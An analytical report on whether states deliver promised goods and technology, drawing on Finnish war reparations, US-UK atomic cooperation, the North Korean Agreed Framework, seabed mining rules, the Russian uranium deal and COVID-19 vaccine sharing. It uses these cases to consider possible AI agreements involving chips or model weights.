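Reparations were still a heavy burden on Finland. The goods cost more than their official prices, with later estimates ranging from $445 million to $570 million. Pihkala calculates that reparations took 4.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year in 1945–47 and 1.5% in 1950–52, while Mitrunen gives an average of 4% for the whole period. The historian Niall Ferguson estimates that Germany's payments, including cash, averaged 2.4% of national income from 1919 to 1932. Finland gave up more relative to its economy than Germany did, although Germany's figure is low partly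 because it defaulted.

Refusing to deliver the goods would have been extremely dangerous for Finland. A Soviet-led commission monitored its compliance from Helsinki until September 1947, and the Soviet Union leased a military base twelve miles from the capital. When Finland was considering American reconstruction aid in July 1947, the commission reminded its prime minister that the reparation terms could become harsher, and Finland stayed out of the aid programme.

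Finland's deliveries depended on state support as well as fear. The state bought the goods from companies, supplied them with machinery, and helped them find materials and skills. This took about a quarter of all state spending from 1945 to 1947. Finnish manufacturers therefore had a paying customer, whereas many German coal owners had faced a price below what they could earn from exports.

Foreign credit helped too. Finland borrowed a net $126 million in long-term loans between 1945 and 1948, mainly from Sweden and the United States. The American government barred Finland from spending the American loans on reparations, but a loan for coal or cotton could still free Finnish money for other uses.

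The Soviet Union also badly needed ships and machinery, whereas the Allies had left German dyes in storage. Finland's shipyards and metal industry came to depend on later Soviet orders, and Pihkala suggests that this dependence helped secure future cooperation. Finally, the deliveries made little difference to the balance of power between the two countries, since the Soviet Union could already overwhelm Finland. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a state would arm another nearly as strong as itself.

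### Whether the deliveries made Finland stronger

To test whether reparations built up Finnish industry, Mitrunen compares the industries that produced them with other Finnish manufacturing from 1934 to 1970. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed rather than its initial size. For example, if output rose by 80% in the reparations industries and by 50% in the others, the estimated effect of reparations would be 30 percentage points. This works only if the two groups would have grown similarly without reparations, so Mitrunen checks that they had followed similar trends before the war.

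Production and employment in the reparation industries grew more and stayed higher after deliveries ended. Places with more of these industries before the war also became more industrial. Their residents had higher incomes in the 1970s, and children and young adults there got more education. The gains came mainly from advanced industries such as shipbuilding and machinery, which had to install new equipment and train workers. Less advanced industries mostly filled their orders with existing capacity.

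Mitrunen also compares these industries with the same industries in Norway, which owed no reparations, to check whether they were growing everywhere, and finds similar effects. The comparison is imperfect because Norway received about $255 million in American aid, which would distort the result if it favoured some of these industries over others.

Other researchers are more cautious about the reparations' importance. *Valtion komennossa, mutta itsenäisesti*, a study of one Finnish engineering works, cites the view that the programme succeeded because the metal industry had already developed strongly in the 1920s and 1930s. *Ekonomiczne aspekty reparacji wojennych Finlandii*, a Polish study, finds that reparations played only a part in Finland's growth. Some companies clearly had skills to build on. Valmet, a large maker of military aircraft, quickly switched to paper machines and diesel locomotive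 engines, according to Inventing Europe's *Constructive reparations*.

Mitrunen gives convincing evidence that the duty left Finland with larger and more advanced industries, but not that Finland was better off than it would have been without the debt. The state could have spent the same money on factories and kept their output, and Finland also missed out on American aid.

A state that builds chip factories or data centres to meet a delivery duty under an AI agreement keeps them when the duty ends, as Finland kept its shipyards. Handing over the weights of a model the state has already trained gives it no comparable capacity.

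### Factories taken from Germany after 1945

The Soviet Union also dismantled many factories in its occupation zone in Germany and shipped the equipment home. Machines arrived without the suppliers, spare parts and experienced workers that had made them productive, and some rusted beside railway lines before anyone could install them. In 1946 the Soviet authorities turned about 200 large plants into Soviet-owned companies that kept producing in Germany. They also moved more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union, which suggests that they recognised the value of the workers' knowledge.

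Germany's enemies had the same difficulty during the First World War when they tried to make dyes from confiscated German patents. The U.S. State Department notes that in many cases essential details were missing. A state that seized a data centre would also need electricity, replacement parts and engineers. Stolen model weights are easier to use because a copy loses nothing in transit, but they still require suitable hardware and people who can run it.

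### The limits of historical cases

Counting well-known cases would give a misleading rate of non-delivery, because they include too many failures. Historians write about the Ruhr because it was a disaster, but few people remember the thousands of private delivery contracts or the coal programme for the summer of 1929. Finland is famous because it completed its debt, which was unusual enough to become part of its national history. Hungary and Romania also owed the Soviet Union reparations and received similar reductions, but they appear much less often in discussions of reparations.

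The states owed goods in these cases could also coerce the debtor in ways that are rarely available. France could send troops into the coalfield, and the Soviet Union could threaten Finland's independence. A state waiting for chips from a nuclear power has no comparable option, and the law on countermeasures would forbid it to use force anyway. Without that pressure, a state that owes goods might deliver less than Germany or Finland did.

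But both debtors had lost a war, and the victors largely dictated what they owed. Many Germans saw reparations as a national humiliation, which gave politicians a reason to resist even deliveries the country was able to make. A government that freely chose its obligations and received something in return might face less opposition at home. Nobody can tell from these two cases which of these differences would matter more.

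## Promises to share nuclear and seabed technology

Some governments have promised each other strategic technology and materials voluntarily, rather than as reparations after a defeat, with very different results. The United States stopped sharing atomic know-how with Britain soon after their wartime collaboration. It later arranged fuel oil for North Korea for almost eight years, but the two reactors promised in the same deal were never finished. States removed a duty to share seabed mining technology before anyone could invoke it. Russia, by contrast, delivered reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and finished in the year it was due, despite several stoppages.

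### Britain, the United States and the atomic bomb

British physicists did much of the early work on the atomic bomb, but by 1943 the American project was far larger. President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed that August to pool their efforts. Their *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, set different rules for science and engineering. Researchers working on the same part of the project would have "full and effective interchange of information and ideas". The two countries would share information about large plants only under ad hoc arrangements that a joint committee approved as a way to finish the bomb sooner. Churchill also gave up any postwar industrial or commercial benefit beyond what the American president considered fair.

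The two leaders went further at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944, agreeing that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Few American officials knew of this agreement. Roosevelt died seven months later, and someone had misfiled the American copy among his papers.

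In November 1945 President Harry Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American help with the designs. Attlee argued that cooperation had to include engineering knowledge, because the wartime division of labour had left that knowledge with the Americans. Truman replied in April 1946 that the Quebec Agreement had created no duty to supply plant designs after the war, according to an extract from his memoirs in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*. He also told Attlee that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science. Truman was probably right about the Quebec text, but Attlee had a better case under the Hyde Park paper.

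The promise was harder to fix because it was secret. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register new treaties, which the UN then publishes, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before the UN's court. When the two sides tried to write a clearer agreement in 1946, the American negotiators objected that they would have to register it, and that doing so could upset the UN talks on international control of atomic energy. They also worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

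Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed, and it tightly restricted data on weapons and the production of their materials. Most legislators had never seen the Quebec Agreement, which Britain did not publish until 1954. According to a University of Cambridge archive summary of his letter, Attlee later told Churchill that Congress had not known of a clause requiring each country's consent before the other used the bomb against a third country, and that the clause exceeded the president's powers.

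In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained that the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The American ambassador replied that legislation bound his government, as he reported in a telegram (Douglas, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). International law does not normally accept that excuse, but Britain could not take a secret agreement between leaders to any court.

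Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new supplies of uranium ore equally. Stocks piled up in Britain far beyond what its young programme could use, while the American programme ran short. Arneson's memorandum lists what Washington wanted when it reopened talks in November 1947, including the British stockpile and a satisfactory share of ore from the Belgian Congo. The resulting *modus vivendi* of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and gave the United States most of the available ore. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, but only as far as each country's laws allowed. Ore deliveries were easy to measure, but the United States could limit how much information it shared, and Arneson acknowledges that it was more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked.

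Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, so withholding American designs no longer kept it from having either. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which made American leaders more eager to pool research with an ally. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the president share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed a new agreement that July. Britain later sent plutonium to the United States in exchange for enriched uranium and tritium.

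A shrinking lead can therefore make an obligor more willing to share, although the bargaining models suggest that it should fear a near-equal most. This case probably differs from the models because the United States feared the Soviet Union, not Britain. By 1958, the United States could share while giving up little of its lead over Britain, and sharing strengthened a partner against the Soviet Union.

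### Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, two larger ones under construction, and a partly built plant for extracting the plutonium from used fuel. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze these facilities and agreed to dismantle them eventually. The United States would arrange two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first of these was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, with deliveries starting within three months and reaching 500,000 tons a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*.

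These duties were less binding than they appeared. KEDO, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, which the United States, South Korea and Japan set up to do the work, later described the American duty as one to "finance and construct" the reactors. But Clinton (1994), in *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, promised only to use "the full powers of my office to facilitate arrangements" for them, which he could do even if others refused to pay and nothing was built. The Agreed Framework was also an executive agreement rather than a treaty approved by the Senate, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* stresses how much the administration depended on Congress to carry it out. Congress refused to fund the reactors, leaving South Korea and Japan to pay for nearly all of the work, and its limits on oil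 funding contributed to late shipments.

The parties staged their duties so that neither had to give up its main asset early. North Korea stopped its reactor at once and let inspectors watch the site, but for at least five years it did not have to dismantle the reactor or allow a fuller inspection of suspected waste sites (Congressional Research Service 2001). It also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in sealed storage in the country. KEDO would not install the key nuclear parts of the new reactors until inspectors had accounted for North Korea's past plutonium production. Either side could therefore stop without having lost much, though it would not yet have received what it wanted most.

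In most years, roughly the promised volume of oil arrived, though often late. The reactors fell much further behind. The partners argued over costs, a North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea in 1996, and Japan temporarily froze its contribution after North Korea fired a rocket over Japanese territory in 1998. When North Korea withdrew many of its labourers in a dispute over pay, KEDO brought in workers from Uzbekistan. It poured the first concrete for a reactor building in August 2002, though the reactors were due to be ready in 2003.

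In October 2002 an American delegation told North Korean officials that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO's board suspended oil shipments from December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the Yongbyon reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. KEDO halted construction later that year and abandoned the reactors in 2006, with about a third of the work done. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

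The United States said North Korea broke the agreement by enriching uranium. The freeze covered only the plutonium facilities, but North Korea had also agreed to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. American officials said the North Koreans had admitted to the enrichment programme at the October meeting, but North Korea denied making any such admission.

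North Korea maintained that the United States had defaulted first. The reactors were years late, and the United States had kept most of its sanctions despite promising to move towards normal political and economic relations. It had also promised to give North Korea formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against it. But in January 2002 President George W. Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", and plans for American nuclear forces that leaked that year named it as a possible target.

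Both accounts describe real failures, but the secret enrichment was more serious than the missed date because it undermined the purpose of the bargain. The missed date was partly North Korea's doing, and it was visible to everyone, so the parties could have renegotiated it. However, how far the enrichment programme had advanced by 2002 remains disputed, whereas the plutonium freeze had held for eight years and its collapse gave North Korea material for several bombs within months.

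No court or arbitrator could decide between these accounts. The only remedies were for the United States to withhold oil and for North Korea to end the freeze. North Korea lost part of its electricity supply when the oil stopped, but ending the freeze gave it plutonium from the stored fuel rods. Using these remedies therefore left the United States worse off than the breach it was punishing had.

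### Seabed mining technology

In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start collecting metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor, and developing countries feared that only rich states would have the machines to do it. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, created an International Seabed Authority to license mining beyond national waters. It also provided for the Authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would compete with private miners.

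Article 5 of the convention's Annex III required every private miner to promise to supply its technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms if asked. The Enterprise could invoke the promise only if it could not get equivalent equipment and know-how on the open market. A miner using another company's technology had to get the owner's assurance that the Enterprise could have it too, or stop using it. A similar promise covered developing countries planning to mine. The Enterprise could invoke these promises until ten years after it began commercial production.

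This duty had much stronger remedies than the atomic and Korean agreements. A dispute over whether the terms were fair could go to binding commercial arbitration, and the Authority could fine a miner or, for serious violations, suspend or cancel its contract. The miner needed the contract to keep working its site, so the threat of losing it gave the Authority economic leverage.

The states that might have had to share technology responded by staying out of the convention. The United States refused to sign in 1982, and mandatory technology transfer was one of President Ronald Reagan's main objections. Britain, West Germany and other industrial states also held back. They had companies with seabed technology and had passed national laws letting those companies explore without the Authority. By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen, commercial mining looked distant, and the convention was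 about to enter into force with very few industrial members. Negotiators rewrote the mining rules in an implementing agreement adopted in July 1994, four months before the convention took effect.

Under the new rules, set out in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Transfer of Technology*, the Enterprise and developing states must seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot obtain it, the Authority "may request" that miners and their governments help them acquire it. The new agreement expressly sets aside Article 5, and under the United Nations text it prevails over the old mining rules wherever the two conflict. The United States signed the next day, according to the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), but the Senate has never approved ratification.

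No miner ever delivered technology under Article 5 or broke the duty to deliver it, so a count of compliance would miss this case. This is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues identified. Strong enforcement did not help the states that wanted the technology, because the states that had it could still refuse to join.

Softer duties survived elsewhere in the convention, where states promise to "endeavour" to create favourable conditions for transferring marine technology. A party owed this duty would struggle to prove that a state had failed to endeavour. *Marine Technology Transfer Under a BBNJ Treaty* finds that states have done little to implement these provisions compared with the technology transfer rules in other conventions. An intergovernmental body did not adopt the guidelines that the convention called for until 2003, two decades after the convention itself.

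### Russian weapons uranium for American reactors

Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel contains 4 to 5%. Diluting weapons uranium turns it into fuel that power stations can buy. The United States and Russia signed the *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* in February 1993, when Russia was short of money and American officials feared that its bomb material might be stolen. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes, at a rate of at least 10 tonnes a year for five years and at least 30 tonnes a year after that. American purchases depended on the availability of government funds, and either side could withdraw on 12 months' notice.

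*Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), an account by a State Department official, gives the figures for a typical year. Russia mixed 30 tonnes of uranium containing 90% uranium-235 with 885 tonnes containing 1.5%, which made 915 tonnes containing 4.4%. The mixture was worth about $700 million. Roughly $450 million of that was for enrichment (concentrating the uranium-235), and $250 million was for the natural uranium that an ordinary supplier would have started with.

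USEC, an American company that the government created and later privatised, bought the fuel from the Russian state company Tenex and paid promptly for the enrichment part as shipments arrived. At 30 tonnes a year, Russia never risked much more than 6% of the total in a single year, and it could stop shipping if the money stopped. The United States risked little money because it paid after delivery, with one large exception. In January 1994, on the day that USEC and Tenex signed the first contract, the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a statement committing Ukraine to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory. The United States then advanced Russia $160 million to finance reactor fuel for Ukraine as compensation, and Russia repaid the advance in later shipments.

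Monitoring covered the whole route. American experts visited the four Russian plants where workers cut up, oxidised and diluted the weapons metal, and instruments on the outside of the pipes measured enrichment and flow as the streams mixed. Russia could inspect USEC's facility and five American fuel factories to check that nobody diverted the uranium to military use. According to Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, Russia would not let anyone dilute the weapons material abroad because its exact isotopic make-up was secret. The monitoring in Russia let Americans confirm that weapons uranium went into the pipe without taking possession of any.

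The hardest dispute was over the natural uranium portion of the price. The contract required USEC to pay this portion only when it used or sold the uranium, not on delivery. USEC had no use for the uranium and could not sell it, because American producers had brought a case against cheap Soviet imports in 1991 and the settlement effectively kept Russian natural uranium off the American market while prices were low. The uranium piled up while Russia received two-thirds of the value of its shipments. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, both former Russian officials, blame import quotas that Congress set in 1996. Timbie sees those quotas as an attempt to let the uranium in gradually. He and UxC, a trade source, trace the later problems to the payment clause.

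Russia cut back its shipments, leaving them 9 tonnes short of the 24 tonnes of weapons uranium due in 1998. That summer, three Western companies had backed out of buying the natural uranium because USEC was about to sell large stocks of its own. The two governments rescued the arrangement in March 1999. The United States bought the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries for $325 million and kept it off the market for ten years. The Western companies got an option to buy most of the rest, and Russia could take back whatever they declined. USEC later committed to buying the missing enrichment as well, so the shortfall delayed the programme but did not reduce it. American power stations had fuel throughout because USEC drew on its inventories.

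The receiving side also caused delays. According to the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, Russia offered fuel from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium in 1996, but USEC wanted no more than 12 because larger imports would make its own plants less profitable. It eventually took 13.4. USEC's commercial interests conflicted with the treaty again in 1999, when market prices fell below the fixed price it paid Russia and it asked the government for compensation. USEC dropped the request after the government began interviewing possible replacements. The power to replace USEC was more useful than a lawsuit because the company wanted to keep control of Russian supplies.

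In 2000 an unrelated creditor nearly stopped the trade. Noga, a Swiss company with an arbitration award against Russia, went to court in New York and Kentucky, where it could have seized the uranium payments and the stored uranium. Russia suspended shipments in May because of this threat, although both governments wanted them to continue. In June, Clinton (2000) declared a national emergency in *Executive Order 13159* and blocked anyone from seizing Russian property connected with the agreement. Russia resumed deliveries soon after.

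Prices caused another interruption at the start of 2002. The original contract set a price of $82.10 per unit of enrichment work, and a later agreement raised it with inflation to about $90 while market prices fell. The companies then agreed that from 2003 the price would be set at a discount from published market prices averaged over three years. The governments approved this formula in June 2002, with a provision for adjustments so that Russia would receive at least $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013. With the formula, the parties did not have to renegotiate every year, and the averaging meant that a brief price swing would not give either of them a strong reason to quit.

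In a 2003 dispute, Tenex cancelled its contract with GNSS, a private company that bought Russia's share of the natural uranium and sold it to American power stations. Tenex agreed to supply those customers itself, and the intergovernmental agreement survived. In 2007 a Stockholm tribunal rejected GNSS's claims for nearly $1 billion in lost profit, according to the industry site uranium.info.

The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. By then USEC had bought more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel made from the full 500 tonnes, the equivalent of 20,000 warheads, according to its *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013).

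### Reversibility, reciprocity and power

| | Atomic collaboration | North Korean oil and reactors | Seabed technology | Uranium purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the obligor take back a delivery? | No, once engineers had learned the designs | Not the oil; it could stop building the reactors | No, once another miner had the know-how | Natural uranium only, as an equivalent amount |
| What did the obligee give in return? | Wartime research, and later ore | A freeze it could end within weeks | A mining licence that some states thought unnecessary | Money after each shipment |
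| What would full delivery have done to the obligor's capability? | Weakened an American monopoly | Little direct harm, but energy for an adversary | Reduced its companies' commercial lead | Used up surplus stock |

The uranium purchase succeeded even though it was hard to reverse. Once the fuel was in an American power station, Russia could not easily turn it back into bomb material. Russia sent the uranium in small shipments and a payment followed each one, so neither side had to trust the other with much at once. Plant designs are harder to divide into small exchanges, because an engineer who has seen most of a design may be able to work out the rest.

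It also mattered when each side had to deliver. Britain contributed its scientists during the war and asked for the engineering information afterwards, when the United States had already received most of the benefit. Russia could withhold deliveries in the following months if it was not paid. In the Korean case both sides could also stop, but the oil and the freeze were only temporary substitutes for the reactors and dismantlement, which neither side had yet delivered.

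Russia also gave up less relative power than one might expect from the amount of uranium it handed over. Vladimir Rybachenkov, using Western estimates, told a parliamentary hearing in 1999 that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of weapons uranium, and the American stock was of similar size. The United States received the uranium in diluted form and had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, so its arsenal did not grow. A state that owed model weights could similarly hand over a weaker model, but only if the recipient would accept one.

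Money explains part of the success. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put total revenue at up to $17 billion. In 1999, a year after a financial crisis, the proceeds made up almost 3% of Russian federal revenue. Nationalist legislators called the sale robbery that year and proposed withdrawing, but the parliament rejected the idea. Timbie hoped in 2004 that a second agreement might cover another 500 tonnes. By 2013 Russia was richer and wanted the remaining surplus for its own nuclear industry, so it did not intend to extend the arrangement. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) reports that Tenex had already agreed to keep supplying USEC after the programme ended, but with ordinary commercial fuel.

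## Vaccine supply pledges during shortages

Russia kept shipping reactor fuel for almost two decades partly because it had far more weapons uranium than it needed, but vaccine producers have no such surplus in a pandemic. A duty to share vaccines falls due when every government wants the same doses for its own people. Vaccines are the best-documented modern test of a duty to hand over goods, because governments, companies and international agencies counted doses almost week by week during COVID-19.

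### The influenza framework of 2011

For decades countries sent samples of new flu viruses to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies used the samples to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, arguing that it got little in return. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 supported its complaint. Australia told the manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting vaccine to the United States, and the United States postponed promised donations until high-risk Americans had access to the vaccine. WHO distributed 78 million donated doses to poorer countries, generally after paying customers had received theirs.

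In 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which a company must sign a contract with WHO to receive virus samples. A vaccine maker must accept at least two of six commitments: donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production, reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at affordable prices, donate antiviral drugs, reserve antiviral drugs at affordable prices, license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries for fair royalties, or license it to them without royalties.

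The vaccine shares apply to real-time production. A factory that makes 10 million doses a week and has promised 10% owes WHO a million doses that week, and it can't fill its other orders first. This addresses the main fault of the 2009 donations. Using a percentage also keeps the pledge achievable when production falls. If contamination cuts the week's output to 4 million doses, the company owes only 400,000.

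The contracts now secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, but some are with research institutions and diagnostics makers, so the total doesn't show how many vaccine makers have joined.

Companies have often negotiated the shares down, because a footnote lets WHO accept anything from 5 to 20%. Of the first nine vaccine makers to sign, only Novartis promised to donate the full 10%. The others promised between 7.5 and 9%, most reserved about 2% for purchase, and none agreed to transfer technology. At that stage, the promised donations came to about 230 million doses. The two-thirds intended for developing countries would have covered about 4% of their people with one dose each, or 2% if each person needed two.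 Another nine vaccine makers used WHO's laboratory network without signing. A company can avoid the contract by getting a sample directly from a government or by working from the virus's genetic sequence.

Even a full 10% share competes with rich governments' advance purchase contracts, which fall due in the same weeks. Suppose a company expects to make 100 million doses in three months, promises 10% of its output to WHO and sells governments fixed quantities totalling 90 million. If it makes only 60 million, it owes WHO 6 million and has 54 million left for governments expecting 90 million. The government of the country where the factory is located may be among those left short.

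Some competing buyers are not rich. In 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) signed an agreement with the manufacturer CSL Seqirus to reserve pandemic flu vaccine for Latin America and the Caribbean, with part of the production in Argentina. Doses made there would not be subject to other countries' export bans, but Argentina could still impose its own.

Export bans are the more serious weakness of the framework. WHO's contracts excuse a company from liability if an embargo, a requisition or another act of government prevents delivery. The exemption is fair to the company, which can hardly defy its own government, but it leaves WHO without a claim against anyone. WHO has asked governments for assurances that they would let its doses leave the country, but nobody knows whether they would keep such assurances in a pandemic.

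Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the framework the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. It functions in that companies sign contracts and pay money. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network owe a yearly cash contribution, as WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* explains, and they have paid $350 million so far. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so companies have never had to hand over vaccine under the framework.

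### COVAX and its main supplier

COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for all countries, faced a shortage. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, ran it with WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but one participating organisation has put the number delivered by then at roughly 950 million.

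COVAX's main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by number of doses, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In late March 2021, as infections rose steeply in India, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports. By then, Serum had supplied COVAX with about 28 million doses, and COVAX had expected up to 90 million in March and April combined. Serum did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November.

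Until then, India had allowed about 60 million doses to be exported to more than 70 countries, although only about one in thirty Indians had received a first dose. By early May, it was reporting about 400,000 new infections a day. Its change in policy fits the bargaining models' predictions for a shortage.

COVAX had little legal recourse. Serum owed it the doses but could not export them without the Indian government's consent, and the government had not promised to deliver them. Indian officials also denied that they had imposed a ban. A party with a treaty right to the doses would therefore have had to prove that a restriction existed before arguing whether trade law's exception for temporary shortages excused it.

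The export restrictions account for only part of the missing 1.05 billion doses. If Serum had sent 50 million a month, the amount expected for April, COVAX would have received about 400 million more over the eight months of the stoppage. The loss may have been larger, because Serum more than doubled its output later in the year, but COVAX would have had to share the extra doses with Serum's other customers.

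Late funding also reduced deliveries. COVAX had to raise money from donors before it could order much, while the United States, Britain and the European Union placed large orders in mid-2020. COVAX did not sign a contract with Moderna until May 2021, five months after Americans began receiving the company's vaccine.

By late 2020, rich countries with about a seventh of the world's population had reserved roughly half of the doses that the leading manufacturers expected to make. Critics called this hoarding, because some governments had ordered enough to vaccinate their people several times over. Ordering from several companies was reasonable at first, when nobody knew which vaccines would work, but keeping the surplus was harder to defend once several had succeeded. Late funding and rich countries' early orders left COVAX heavily dependent on one manufacturer, which is why one government's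 decision did so much damage.

Serum's shipments stopped because it lacked permission to export, not because of patents. It had a licence, a working factory and finished doses. Patents may partly explain why few other factories could replace it, though a lack of manufacturing know-how was probably the greater obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed on a limited patent waiver only in June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce, so there is little evidence of what an earlier waiver would have achieved.

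Technical failures worsened the shortage. Contamination at an American plant ruined millions of Johnson & Johnson doses. COVAX had also ordered a large supply of Novavax's vaccine, which WHO did not approve until December 2021. Gavi later demanded that Novavax return its advance payments, and they settled in 2024 for up to $475 million, partly as credit towards future vaccines. Gavi could recover some of its money, but by then the doses it had paid for were no longer urgently needed.

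The number of doses delivered also overstates what recipients could use. Rich countries donated surplus vaccine through COVAX in late 2021. In December alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because they would soon expire, but a donor can still include refused doses in the total it announces.

### The European Union's suit against AstraZeneca

The European Union's legal position was stronger than COVAX's. In August 2020 the European Commission signed a contract under Belgian law with AstraZeneca for 300 million doses by the end of June 2021. Early in 2021 the company cut its forecast for that date to about 100 million, blaming low yields at a plant in Belgium. In April the Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels and asked for an urgent order.

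| | Total doses for the EU | Deadline or date |
|---|---|---|
| Contract schedule | 300 million | End of June 2021 |
| First deadline the Commission sought | 120 million | End of June 2021 |
| Court order of 18 June | 80.2 million | 27 September 2021 |
| Actual deliveries | About 100 million | End of June 2021 |
| Settlement in September | 300 million | End of March 2022 |

The Commission had also asked for all 300 million doses by the end of September. The court ordered about a quarter of that number, with deadlines in July, August and September and a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. A Belgian minister had revealed that the EU was paying €1.78 a dose, so the penalty was more than five times the price.

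The court's order carried a penalty large enough to matter, but it made almost no difference to deliveries because AstraZeneca was already close to the target. The company had delivered more than 70 million doses when the judge ruled, and it passed the required 80.2 million within two weeks, nearly three months before the final deadline.

Much of the case depended on the wording of the contract, which required AstraZeneca only to make "best reasonable efforts" to deliver on schedule. Assessing those efforts meant examining how the company ran its factories and divided its output among customers, which is harder than counting doses. The judge found that AstraZeneca should have used its British plants to supply the EU as well as Britain. Both sides claimed to have won, and AstraZeneca stressed that the court had given the EU no priority over other customers.

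The European Commission and AstraZeneca settled in September 2021, before a full trial. AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022 and to pay capped rebates on any late doses. The lawsuit may have helped the Commission obtain this firmer schedule. But the last doses were due nine months later than originally planned, and European governments had largely switched to the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, which did more to protect Europeans in 2021 than the court order did.

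While the EU was pressing AstraZeneca for doses, it also restricted vaccine exports. From the end of January 2021, manufacturers needed permission to ship COVID-19 vaccines out of the EU, and in March Italy blocked about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The EU approved nearly all other requests, so its restrictions were far milder than India's. Still, Australia, much like COVAX, had contracted for doses that a foreign government would not allow to be exported.

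### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Article 12 creates the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025). It must donate at least 10% of its production, which is the only firm minimum. It reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with flexibility for each manufacturer's nature and capacity. A factory making 10 million doses a week would have to donate a million and might sell WHO up to a million more.

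These percentages apply only after WHO determines that there is a pandemic emergency. For a lesser international emergency, such as a regional Ebola outbreak, Article 12 requires the annex to include "options" for access but sets no quantity. Governments were still arguing over those quantities in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*.

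Other provisions cover problems that arose in 2021, but in much weaker language. Governments "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. They should avoid national stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed what they expect to need, and must "endeavour" to donate products with enough shelf life. They must also "consider" setting aside part of what they buy for countries that cannot meet their own needs. The agreement provides for technology transfer only on mutually agreed terms, which avoids the compulsory transfer that kept industrial states out of the seabed convention.

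Governments cannot ratify the agreement until they have settled the details of the PABS system in an annex. Sixty must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, left WHO in January 2026 and is unlikely to ratify.

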